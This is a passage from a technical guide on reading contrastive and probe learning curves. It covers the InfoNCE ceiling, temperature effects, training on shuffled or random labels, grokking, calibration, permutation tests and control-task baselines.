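The proof relies on repeated items. If no item occurs twice among $n$ examples, the data could come from a distribution over infinitely many items or from a distribution over a few times $n^2$ items, which would also produce few repeats. The smaller distribution has an entropy of about $2\ln n$ plus a constant. Two variables cannot share more information than either one has entropy, so a procedure that must be right in both cases cannot return more than the smaller distribution's entropy.

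InfoNCE has a ceiling of $\ln n$ when the entire test set is one batch, and other methods that guarantee a lower bound could at best roughly double that ceiling. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This did better than the existing lower bounds in their synthetic tests, but the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information.

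These limits matter for estimating *how much* information two signals share. Detecting whether they share any requires only a validation loss reliably below $\ln N$, and a modest batch is enough for that.

### Temperature and duplicates

Many contrastive networks compute the score as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones, divided by a constant $\tau$ called the temperature. Because the cosine has a limited range, so does the score. In a perfect arrangement, partners have identical vectors and different pairs are as far apart as possible. But $N$ vectors cannot all point away from each other, and the best they can do, given enough dimensions, is a cosine of $-1/(N-1)$ between any two. The lowest possible loss is then

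$$\ln\left(1+(N-1)\,e^{-\frac{N}{(N-1)\tau}}\right).$$

With 256 pairs, the lowest possible loss is 4.55 nats at a temperature of 1, 3.56 at 0.5 and 0.011 at 0.1. At a temperature of 1, even a perfect network gives the true partner a probability of only about 1%. Larger batches don't remove this limit, because the largest possible fall in loss approaches $1/\tau$ nats as the batch grows.

By coincidence, 4.55 is also the lowest possible loss for 256 candidates whose pairs share 1 nat of information. If a curve at a temperature of 1 levels off there, it could be because the data contain no more information or because the score's range is too narrow to reduce the loss further. Lowering the temperature would show which.

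Temperature can also change the loss while the vectors stay the same. Suppose partners have a cosine of 0.3 and all other pairs a cosine of 0. With 256 candidates, the loss is 5.25 at a temperature of 1 and 2.62 at 0.1. A network that adjusts its temperature during training can therefore lower its loss partly by rescaling the cosines.

At low temperatures the loss curve may also start above chance. If an untrained network produces random vectors of 100 numbers, the cosines between them typically differ from zero by about 0.1. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 makes the scores vary by about 1, which raises the loss to about 6.04. The first half nat of the fall may then only mean that the network's predictions have become less confident.

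Duplicate candidates also limit how low the loss can go. If every candidate appears $m$ times in the batch, the copies have identical vectors and scores, so the true partner can get a probability of at most $1/m$ and the loss cannot go below $\ln m$. In a speech experiment, for example, a batch might contain four listeners' recordings of each sentence, with all four paired with the same sound. The loss then cannot go below $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, even if the probe memorises the pairs.

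Pictures of the same kind of object are a milder case, since a network may give them similar vectors. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) compares ordinary contrastive training with a version that uses class labels to remove same-class pictures from the softmax denominator. With ten classes, this removes about a tenth of the candidates and lowers an untrained network's loss by about 0.1 nats, compared with about 0.001 nats for a thousand classes. The representations from the two kinds of training also became more similar as the number of classes grew. But the label-based loss also leaves the true partner out of the denominator, so it can go below zero, and subtracting it from $\ln N$ would not give a valid bound.

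Larger batches can also hurt performance when some of the negatives are wrong. In recommendation data, researchers often treat articles that a reader did not click as negatives, although the reader might have liked some of them. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, performance rose with the number of negatives and then declined. The best number was 4 for recommending news, about 20 for films and 180 for matching headlines to articles. The chance losses at those settings are 1.61, 3.04 and 5.20 nats, so the raw losses of the three best models would not be comparable.

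### Negatives that are not independent

The proof of the bound assumes that the pairs in a batch are independent. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) showed that when the pairs are dependent, InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. In its example, each pair was the sum of a random component shared by the whole batch and another drawn separately for that pair. The estimate was higher than the true mutual information, whereas it stayed below the true value with independent pairs from the same distribution.

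A contrastive estimate can exceed the true mutual information when examples in a batch share a drift. For example, let $x$ be a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and let $y = x + d$, where the drift $d$ is the same for every example in a batch but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 10. Across the whole dataset, the drift hides most of the relationship between $x$ and $y$, so they share only 0.005 nats. Now let the score be the product $xy$. For a given $x$, the drift adds the same amount, $xd$, to every candidate's score, so it cancels in the softmax. In large batches the estimate is therefore about 0.5 nats, a hundred times the true value. The estimate reflects a real relationship between $x$ and $y$ within a batch, but it no longer measures the information they share overall.

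*Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) proves that, for a related estimate, choosing only negatives with scores close to zero can push the result to infinity, whatever the true mutual information. InfoNCE includes the true partner among the candidates, so the same choice could raise its estimate only to $\ln N$.

Researchers still have good reasons to use dependent negatives. Suppose a batch contains 16 recordings from each of 16 speakers. A network that recognises only the voice can rule out 240 of the 256 candidates, which lowers the loss from 5.55 to 2.77 nats without using any information about the words. The bound still holds, because partners do share the speaker's identity, but the network has learned a shortcut. Taking all negatives from the same speaker removes the shortcut but breaks the independence assumption.

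Van den Oord and colleagues tried both same-speaker and mixed-speaker negatives, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. When all the negatives came from other recordings, accuracy was 64.6% with same-speaker negatives and 57.3% with mixed-speaker negatives. When the current recording could also supply negatives, the accuracies were closer, at 65.5% and 64.6% respectively, perhaps because negatives from that recording always come from the same speaker. Same-speaker negatives invalidate the bound, but they gave the better representation for identifying phones in both cases.

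### Does a lower loss mean a better representation?

Tschannen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They cut each image in half, trained networks to match top halves to bottom halves in batches of 128, and then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the vector of the top half. A linear classifier on raw pixels was right about 85% of the time.

One experiment used only invertible networks, which never lose information, so the mutual information between the two vectors stayed the same throughout training. The InfoNCE estimate on test images and the classifier's accuracy rose anyway. In the decomposition from the previous section, the KL term shrank, which means training made existing information easier for the scoring function to use. Another invertible network produced vectors that gave *worse* accuracy than raw pixels, although the information was again unchanged.

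Networks with equal losses still learned representations of different quality. When the team trained two types of network to the same estimate, first 2 nats and then 4, the convolutional network gave clearly higher accuracy than the plain one, although both reached about 94% when trained directly on labels. More flexible scoring functions didn't help. With another lower bound that has no $\ln N$ ceiling, the most flexible function gave the tightest bound, but its vectors barely beat raw pixels. These experiments are small and use an easy dataset, but they show that a lower contrastive loss need not mean a better representation.

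Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* why training can also stall at the ceiling. The gradient for each $x_i$ is a weighted average of the gradients of all candidates' scores, minus the gradient of the true partner's score. The weights are the softmax probabilities, so once the true partner's probability is close to 1, the two parts nearly cancel and rounding errors swamp what is left. Their remedy, FlatNCE, leaves the true partner out of the average. The negatives' weights then always sum to 1, and the negatives with the highest scores get the most weight.

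Chen and colleagues report that FlatNCE consistently outperformed InfoNCE on two image datasets, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. But its training curve gives no evidence of structure, because FlatNCE divides a quantity by its own current value. The loss is therefore always exactly 1, and only the gradient carries information. Anyone who trains with it has to compute an ordinary InfoNCE loss on validation data to see whether the network has learned anything.

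Ryu and colleagues tried to fix the estimate itself with InfoNCE-anchor, which adds an extra answer, "none of these candidates is the true partner", and some batches for which that answer is correct. Ordinary InfoNCE only compares candidates with each other, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The extra answer has a fixed score, so the network must learn how much more probable each pair is than a random pairing. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over true pairs estimates the mutual information directly. This estimate had much less bias than InfoNCE's, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, because it can be too high if the network overestimates the ratio. The more accurate estimates did not improve the learned representations on later tasks.

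### Memorised pairs

Like the general bound, this one holds only for fresh data, because a large enough network can memorise even random pairs.

Rabin and colleagues tested whether contrastive networks overfit in ordinary use. They trained SimCLR for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) on four CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. The validation loss fell until about epoch 500, then began to rise, and the gap between it and the training loss widened.

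To find out why, they split the loss into two parts. One falls when two copies of the same picture have similar vectors, and the other falls when different pictures have dissimilar vectors. On validation data, the part for different pictures kept improving, while the part for matching copies soon got worse. The network had learned to match copies of the training pictures but was getting worse at matching copies of new ones, and it pushed the vectors of all new pictures apart, including those of copies of the same picture. The part for matching copies began to rise well before the total loss did, so they suggest using it to decide when to stop training. They show these curves for only one small dataset and one type of network, and the epoch at which overfitting starts will differ elsewhere.

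### Reporting a contrastive curve

The most useful number to plot is the validation loss minus $\ln N$, where $N$ counts every candidate in the softmax. Zero means chance performance, and $-0.30$ means that the pairs share at least 0.30 nats of information, assuming the pairs are independent and allowing for sampling error. Subtracting $\ln N$ removes most of the effect of batch size, but the result still cannot fall below $-\ln N$, so the batch size should stay the same throughout, with any incomplete last batch left out. Items in a batch also share their candidates, so their losses are not independent, and it is safer to compute error bars from the variation between batches than from individual items.

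The real loss curve is best compared with one from a second run that uses shuffled pairs and the same batch size, temperature and duplicates. For example, suppose the validation loss with 256 candidates is 5.25 nats in the real run, or 0.30 below chance, and 5.60 in the shuffled run, or 0.05 above chance. The shuffled network has then learned nothing that generalizes to new pairs, even if its training loss is close to zero.

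How the researcher shuffles the pairs also matters, as in the mismatched EEG test. Shuffling only within each recording session, in both training and validation data, leaves partners with nothing in common except the session. If the loss then falls as far as it does with the real pairs, the network may have learned only to match sessions.

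## Learning curves on real, shuffled and noisy labels

Retraining a model on shuffled labels shows how far its loss can fall when the labels have no real relationship to the inputs. The best-known experiment of this kind used image classifiers, which are much larger than most probes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on a dataset's true labels, then retrained them with the same settings on randomly drawn labels.

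### Networks that fit random labels

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows results for networks trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, and the other two are plain networks with one and three hidden layers.

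| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

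Training accuracy is close to 100% in every row, while test accuracy ranges from 86% down to chance. Even among the runs with true labels, final training accuracy does not show that Inception classifies new images far better than the plain networks do.

The same thing happened on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. On the true labels, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any settings for the random labels. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. In one exception, on CIFAR-10, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

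Other runs changed the images instead of the labels. In one, the team rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way. This destroys the visual layout but keeps all the information about the label, since anyone who knew the arrangement could undo it. In another, each image got its own random arrangement. In a third, the team replaced the pixels with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The networks fitted the training labels in all three.

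The networks also fitted the training set perfectly when only some of the labels were random. Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew, so the networks were learning the remaining signal and memorising the noise in the same run.

These networks had far more parameters than they needed to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has twelve times as many. This result extends the earlier point about linear probes with more dimensions than examples.

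A network that *could* represent any labelling might still be unable to learn most of them through training. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out this possibility. If training could reach only a limited set of solutions, training error would be close to test error. Random labels make test error high, so training error would have been high too. Instead it was close to zero, so the likelihood ratio for a large network's final training loss is about 1.

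### Does the speed of the fall say anything?

On random labels, the loss started to fall later than on real labels, after several passes through the training set. It then fell quickly, and total training time was longer by only a small constant factor.

The speed at which loss falls is only comparable between runs on the same inputs. Networks started to fit Gaussian noise sooner than they started to fit real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than real images of the same kind of object, so it is easier to give each one an arbitrary label. A difference in speed between two datasets may therefore reflect how spread out their inputs are.

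To see what networks learn first, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random inputs, the counts differed between examples about as much as they would by chance alone. If a network memorised each example separately, no example should be consistently easier than another, so the easy examples suggest that it was using patterns that many of them share.

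They then replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then declined as the network fit the noise, which suggests that the network learned simple patterns before it memorised the random labels. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a likely reason. Examples that share a pattern move the weights in the same direction, while the effects of random labels largely cancel out early in training.

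With more examples, networks took longer to reach 100% training accuracy, and the increase was much larger when part of the data was noise. A new real example mostly repeats patterns the network has already learned, but the network has to memorise each noise example. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels without much reducing validation accuracy on real ones, so it widens the gap between the training curves for real and random labels.

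### Why real labels are usually faster to fit

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out the speed mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. They start from a matrix, called a kernel matrix, that records how similar each pair of training inputs is from the network's point of view. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns of labels across the training set. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the speed at which the network learns the pattern $v_i$. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, the remaining error is approximately

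$$\|y-u(k)\| \approx \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i^\top y)^2},$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels, $u(k)$ the network's predictions, and $v_i^\top y$ the part of the labels that lies along pattern $i$. Each part shrinks by its own constant factor at every step.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, with $\eta\lambda_i = 0.1$ for ten fast patterns and $0.001$ for the other 990, which are slow. After 50 steps, the error along the fast patterns is practically zero, while 90% of the squared error along the slow ones remains. If 90% of the real labels' squared length lies along the fast patterns, 9% of their squared error remains. Random labels spread evenly over all the patterns, so only 1% of their squared length lies along the fast ones and about 90% of their squared error remains. After 10,000 steps, both errors are practically zero.

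Arora and colleagues found this difference in two-class subsets of handwritten digits and CIFAR images. The true labels lay mostly along the fast patterns, while the random labels were spread almost evenly. When they constructed labels along the slowest pattern, training was very slow, as the formula predicts. From the same kernel matrix $H$, they derived an upper bound on test error, $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$, which can be computed from the training data without training a network. As they randomised more of the labels, the bound rose along with the actual test error.

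Their proof needs a hidden layer whose width grows at least with the seventh power of the number of examples, which is far wider than any real network. But for a linear probe with a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, the formula is exact at any size if $H$ contains the inner products between pairs of representations. The patterns the probe learns fastest are then the directions in which the representations vary most. With cross-entropy loss, the formula is only a guide.

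This also limits the use of speed as evidence. A shortcut feature that accounts for much of the variation in the representations will make the loss fall quickly, while a property that the model encodes in directions with little variation may take as long to fit as random labels do.

Training speed also depends on the initial weights. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, first trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In some settings, the network learned the second set faster than one trained from scratch, even when the new labels were also random. Its first layer had adapted to the structure of the images, which randomizing the labels does not change. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, the first stage slowed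 the second.

A fair comparison keeps the inputs, starting weights and settings the same and changes only the labels. Suppose a ten-class probe has a training loss of 1.20 nats after five epochs on the real labels, while 99 runs on shuffled labels all end between 2.21 and 2.28. Even without a validation set, this is good evidence that the labels are related to the representations, and it remains so even if every run would eventually reach zero loss. It doesn't show how well the probe would do on new examples, or whether it relies on the property of interest.

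### Validation loss that falls very late

The validation loss is stronger evidence, but it can mislead if measured at the wrong point in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. The network saw a random half of the 9,312 possible equations, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and had to predict the answers to the rest.

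Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and became close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell again. Most researchers would have stopped training long before that and concluded that the network had only memorised the table.

For another rule, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, that conclusion might have been right. The network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. After 10,000 steps, the validation curves for the two rules would have looked similarly flat. Both rules are real structure, so the failure on the second shows only that this network did not learn it in the time allowed.

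Long delays were typical when there was barely enough training data. In another task, when 25% to 30% of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, the training and validation curves stayed close together. Weight decay helped more than any other change, and more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the alternatives.

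This delay, which Power and colleagues named grokking, also occurs outside arithmetic and in simple models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. Miller and colleagues also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions with irrelevant information. This could affect probes, because language-model representations have thousands of dimensions, most of them probably irrelevant to any one property.

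A linear probe can fit its training data long before it predicts new examples well, and one cause is its random starting weights. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, some directions in the space of weights have no effect on the training predictions. Fitting the training data doesn't change the starting weights in those directions, but they add noise to the predictions for new examples. Only weight decay removes them. If it shrinks the weights by one part in 10,000 at every step, reducing this noise to 1% of its original size takes about 46,000 steps, although the probe may have fitted its training data after a few hundred. A probe whose weights start at zero avoids this particular delay.

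Weight decay isn't the whole explanation, because the division experiment used none. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which a model learns one useful feature and also fits irrelevant ones. The weight on the useful feature can be almost right while the leftover weights on the others keep test accuracy below the chosen target, sometimes permanently. This effect is strongest when the dataset is almost too large for the model to fit perfectly. According to a review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), theorists can now predict the delay in such models from the sample size, the regularisation and the geometry of the problem.

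How researchers split the data can also matter. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, again used modular arithmetic but replaced the usual random split with one that respects the problem's symmetry. With this split, validation performance never recovered. They argue that grokking occurs when the weights that give low training loss differ from those that give low validation loss, and that no training settings will produce it once the two sets of weights match.

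The length of the delay depends on how it is defined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts the epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. It classifies a model size as grokking only if all ten of its training runs show a delay. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which looks for delays in how language models learn grammar, sets both thresholds at 80% because its grammar test has only two options per question.

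A late fall in loss on a clean validation set is as good evidence of a real relation as an early one. But the loss is more likely to dip by luck at some point in a long run, so the shuffled runs have to be equally long.

### Validation error that falls twice

In epoch-wise double descent, the error on new examples falls, rises and falls again within one training run. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues with first reporting the effect in 2019. The paper shows it in convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The error fell a second time only in networks wide enough to fit all the training labels.

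Epochwise double descent seems to require wrong labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of wrong labels from 0% to 10%, with ten runs for each combination of network width and noise. Below 2.5% there was no double descent at any width, while at 10% it was strong in the widest networks. The sequence fits what Arpit and colleagues saw, with the network learning the shared patterns first and then damaging its predictions by fitting the wrong labels. It is harder to explain why the predictions later improve again.

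*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) applied linear probes to the representations of such a network. The probes predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network itself did, on both training and test images. While the network's test accuracy was dropping, the probes' accuracy stopped improving, and other measures suggested that the representations were getting worse. Both the double descent and these signs disappeared when the noise was removed.

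Labels for probing often come from annotators or software, both of which make mistakes, so noise of a few per cent is realistic. Double descent is a smaller problem than grokking for detecting structure, because if the loss first dips well below chance, that is evidence of structure whatever the curve does afterwards. Stopping training early could still lead to an underestimate of how much information the probe can extract.

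Test error follows a similar curve as models get larger. It often peaks at the size just large enough to fit the training set, then falls again. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that more label noise raises this peak. Someone who tries a single probe near that size could conclude that a representation holds little information when a much smaller or larger probe would have found more.

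### Validation loss that rises while accuracy improves

Test loss can also rise while accuracy improves. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images. After they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, the test loss dropped and then began to rise. Over the same period, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%.

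Once a classifier classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights brings the training loss towards zero. It also makes the classifier more confident about new examples, including the ones it gets wrong. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) links the overconfidence of deep networks to this growth in the weights, which cross-entropy encourages.

The effect can be large enough to hide a strong relation. Suppose a probe for two balanced classes is right on 80% of the validation examples and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.693 for chance. After more training, it is right on 82% but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is now 0.84 nats, which is worse than chance.

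Guo and colleagues' remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant after training. The constant is the one that gives the lowest loss on validation data. This changes the confidence but not the answers. In the example, dividing by about 3 lowers the confidence to 82% and the loss to 0.47 nats, so the lower bound on the information is 0.22 nats. The earlier probe's bound was 0.19 nats, so the extra training did help. The final loss should be measured on a separate test set because the constant was fitted to the validation data.

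Larger models are not always overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers at the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. Plotting accuracy next to the loss is still useful, because a probe whose accuracy and loss are both well above chance level is probably overconfident.

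### The permutation test

A single shuffled run shows roughly what to expect without a relation, but not how much that result varies by luck. A permutation test measures the variation. The researcher trains the probe on the real labels and records a score, such as the validation loss. Then the researcher shuffles the labels, trains a new probe from scratch, records its score, and repeats this $m$ times. If $b$ of the shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

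$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If the labels are unrelated to the representations, the real labelling is equivalent to another shuffle. Its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $m+1$ runs, so it comes first with probability $1/(m+1)$. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The 1s in the formula count the real run, and without them a researcher could report $p = 0$ after a few shuffles.

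The p-value estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the real run beats all 99 shuffles, that result had a 1% chance without a relation and at most a 100% chance with one, so the ratio is at most 100. A larger ratio requires more shuffles, and so does a borderline p-value. If unlimited shuffling would give a p-value of 0.05, for example, 99 shuffles will typically give one between 0.02 and 0.10.

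Retraining a hundred times takes little compute for most linear probes and almost none for some. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for signs that a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions, notes that the held-out predictions of a probe fitted by linear regression are a fixed matrix times the labels. Once the matrix has been computed, each shuffle takes a single multiplication. With this shortcut, which isn't available for logistic probes, a thousand shuffles across 24 layers, with 2,000 examples, take seconds on a laptop.

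### Repeating every choice inside the shuffle

Researchers usually train probes on each layer of the language model, with several settings and many checkpoints (saved stages of training), then report the best result, which is partly due to luck. If 29 layers each had an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test on noise, at least one would pass 77% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

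*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how choosing the best layer raises the score on shuffled labels. Its probes predicted whether answers to medical questions were correct. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 by chance. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 across four models and four styles of writing, and reached 0.622 in one case. The probes on real labels scored between 0.710 and 0.770, above even the highest shuffled score. A best-layer score of 0.60 on real labels would be well above the shuffled average but within the range of the best shuffled layers.

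The remedy is to repeat the entire search for each shuffle of the labels and compare the best score on the real labels with the best score from each shuffle. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this for probes that separate true from false statements. It rescans all the layers in each of 200 shuffles and records the highest score. None of these 200 scores reached the highest score on the real labels, which gives $p = 1/201$, or about 0.005.

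The same applies to choosing a checkpoint. Validation loss fluctuates during training, and its lowest point in a shuffled run may well be below chance level. If the researcher reports the real run's lowest validation loss, it has to be compared with the lowest loss from each shuffled run, trained for the same number of epochs with the same stopping rule. Using the real run's best epoch for the shuffled runs would give only the real run the advantage of selection.

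Researchers can easily overlook the need to retune settings such as the strength of weight decay on shuffled labels, because they often chose those settings on the real labels weeks earlier. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) reran all its tuning in each of 200 shuffles. Steps that never use the labels don't need repeating. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes language models for how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, kept the rescaling of its inputs fixed in tests with fixed settings. In tests where it chose the strength of regularisation from the data, it repeated that choice in all 1,000 shuffles.

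*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) states the general rule that researchers may fix their choices in advance or base them on the data without the labels. If they choose whatever suits the real labels best and don't repeat that selection for each shuffle, the test's guarantee no longer applies to the result.

*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes for the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket, sets a separate threshold for each layer because noise is easier to fit in some layers than in others. With 100 shuffles, a layer's threshold is the 96th of its shuffled scores in ascending order, which noise exceeds at most 5% of the time. The real score has to exceed the threshold in five adjacent layers, since it could do so in a single layer by chance. Each shuffle rearranges the labels the same way in every layer, so the researchers can count how often noise alone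 would meet this requirement.

### When shuffling breaks the test

The test assumes that, if there is no relation, every rearrangement of the labels is as probable as the real one. Statisticians call such labels exchangeable. Grouped data often violate this assumption. If 20 people each contribute 100 EEG windows and all of one person's windows share a diagnosis, the real labels come in blocks of 100. Shuffling the labels window by window creates labellings that could never have occurred. Unlike the mismatched EEG test, it also removes any leak along with the relation, so almost any real score looks significant.

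The solution is to shuffle labels between people, keeping each person's recordings together. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) did this for probes on two large EEG models. One probe distinguished patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with a score of 0.836. The 100 shuffled scores averaged 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.073, and none reached 0.836 ($p = 1/101$). Another probe, which distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, scored 0.670. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of its 100 shuffles scored at least as high ($p = 0.099$).

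Shuffling whole groups leaves fewer possible labellings. With six people, three of them patients, there are only 20 ways to assign the diagnoses. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) points out that the p-value cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of labellings, which here is 0.05. For a probe with two classes, the smallest p-value is usually twice that, 0.10, because a retrained probe does equally well when patients and healthy people swap labels throughout, so the real labelling ties with the swapped one. Six people then cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, however many recordings each one provides.

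When labels vary within a group, shuffling only inside each group can be better. The protein study does this so that every protein keeps its share of pocket-lining parts. If it moved labels between proteins, a probe that had learned only which proteins have large pockets would beat the shuffled runs. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, each true statement has a false partner on the same topic, and a shuffle randomly swaps the two labels within a pair. *Same Evidence, Different Target* gives each group of related scenarios its own random relabelling, so examples in a group that shared a label still share one afterwards.

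When a label and a signal both drift slowly during a recording, they can line up by chance for long stretches. Shuffling the labels across individual time points removes their drift, which makes such chance matches look much rarer than they are. Shifting the whole label sequence in time, with the end wrapping round to the beginning, preserves most of the drift, but it can still mislead if the drift runs in one direction throughout.

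Even a valid permutation test rules out only chance as an explanation. If a clinic had recorded all its patients on one machine and all the healthy volunteers on another, a probe that recognised the machine would perform better on the real labels than on any shuffled set. The EEG study warns that its permutation tests do not rule out every kind of leakage or confounding.

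## Control tasks and untrained networks as baselines for probes

When researchers shuffle labels example by example, a probe learns nothing it can reuse on new examples. If each word always gets the same random label, however, a probe can memorise the labels and apply them to new sentences, because most words recur. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test that measures how well a probe can perform through this kind of memorisation.

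### Random tags that stay with the word

The control task in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" uses the same sentences and the same 45 part-of-speech tags as the real task. It assigns each distinct word one tag at random, drawing common tags more often so that the overall frequencies stay similar. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so if "run" draws "adjective", every "run" in the corpus counts as an adjective. The correct answer for word $x_i$ is $C(x_i)$, where $C$ is the random table. Because the table has no pattern, a probe can't infer one word's tag from the tags of other words. It can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and remembering that word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

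Hewitt and Liang took their vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs (networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a memory after each word). They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text with hand-annotated grammar, and scored them on its development (validation) set.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
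|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones.

A probe can reach 92.8% validation accuracy on a meaningless mapping because most words in the new validation sentences had already appeared in the training data. The highest expected accuracy is the share of validation words that occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Validation loss would fall far below the chance loss, and the lower bound on mutual information would be correct, since a vector that identifies a word does carry information about that word's random tag. But it would be a mistake to conclude that ELMo had learned the random tags. Ruling out word-by-word memorisation requires a split in which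 the validation *words* are new. Accuracy on the control task would then drop to chance, because each word's tag is independent of all the others.

The control score measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no alternative, and is a poor estimate of how much it memorised on the real task. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that a table giving each word its most frequent real tag is right 89.9% of the time on the same corpus. The linear probe scored only 71.2% on random tags. Real tags are probably easier to memorise because words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors and the same tag.

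Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective describes. For the control task, each distinct word got one of three rules at random: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The three rules are easier to apply than English syntax, so this figure is not comparable with the 4.5 for parts of speech.

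### Limits on the probe

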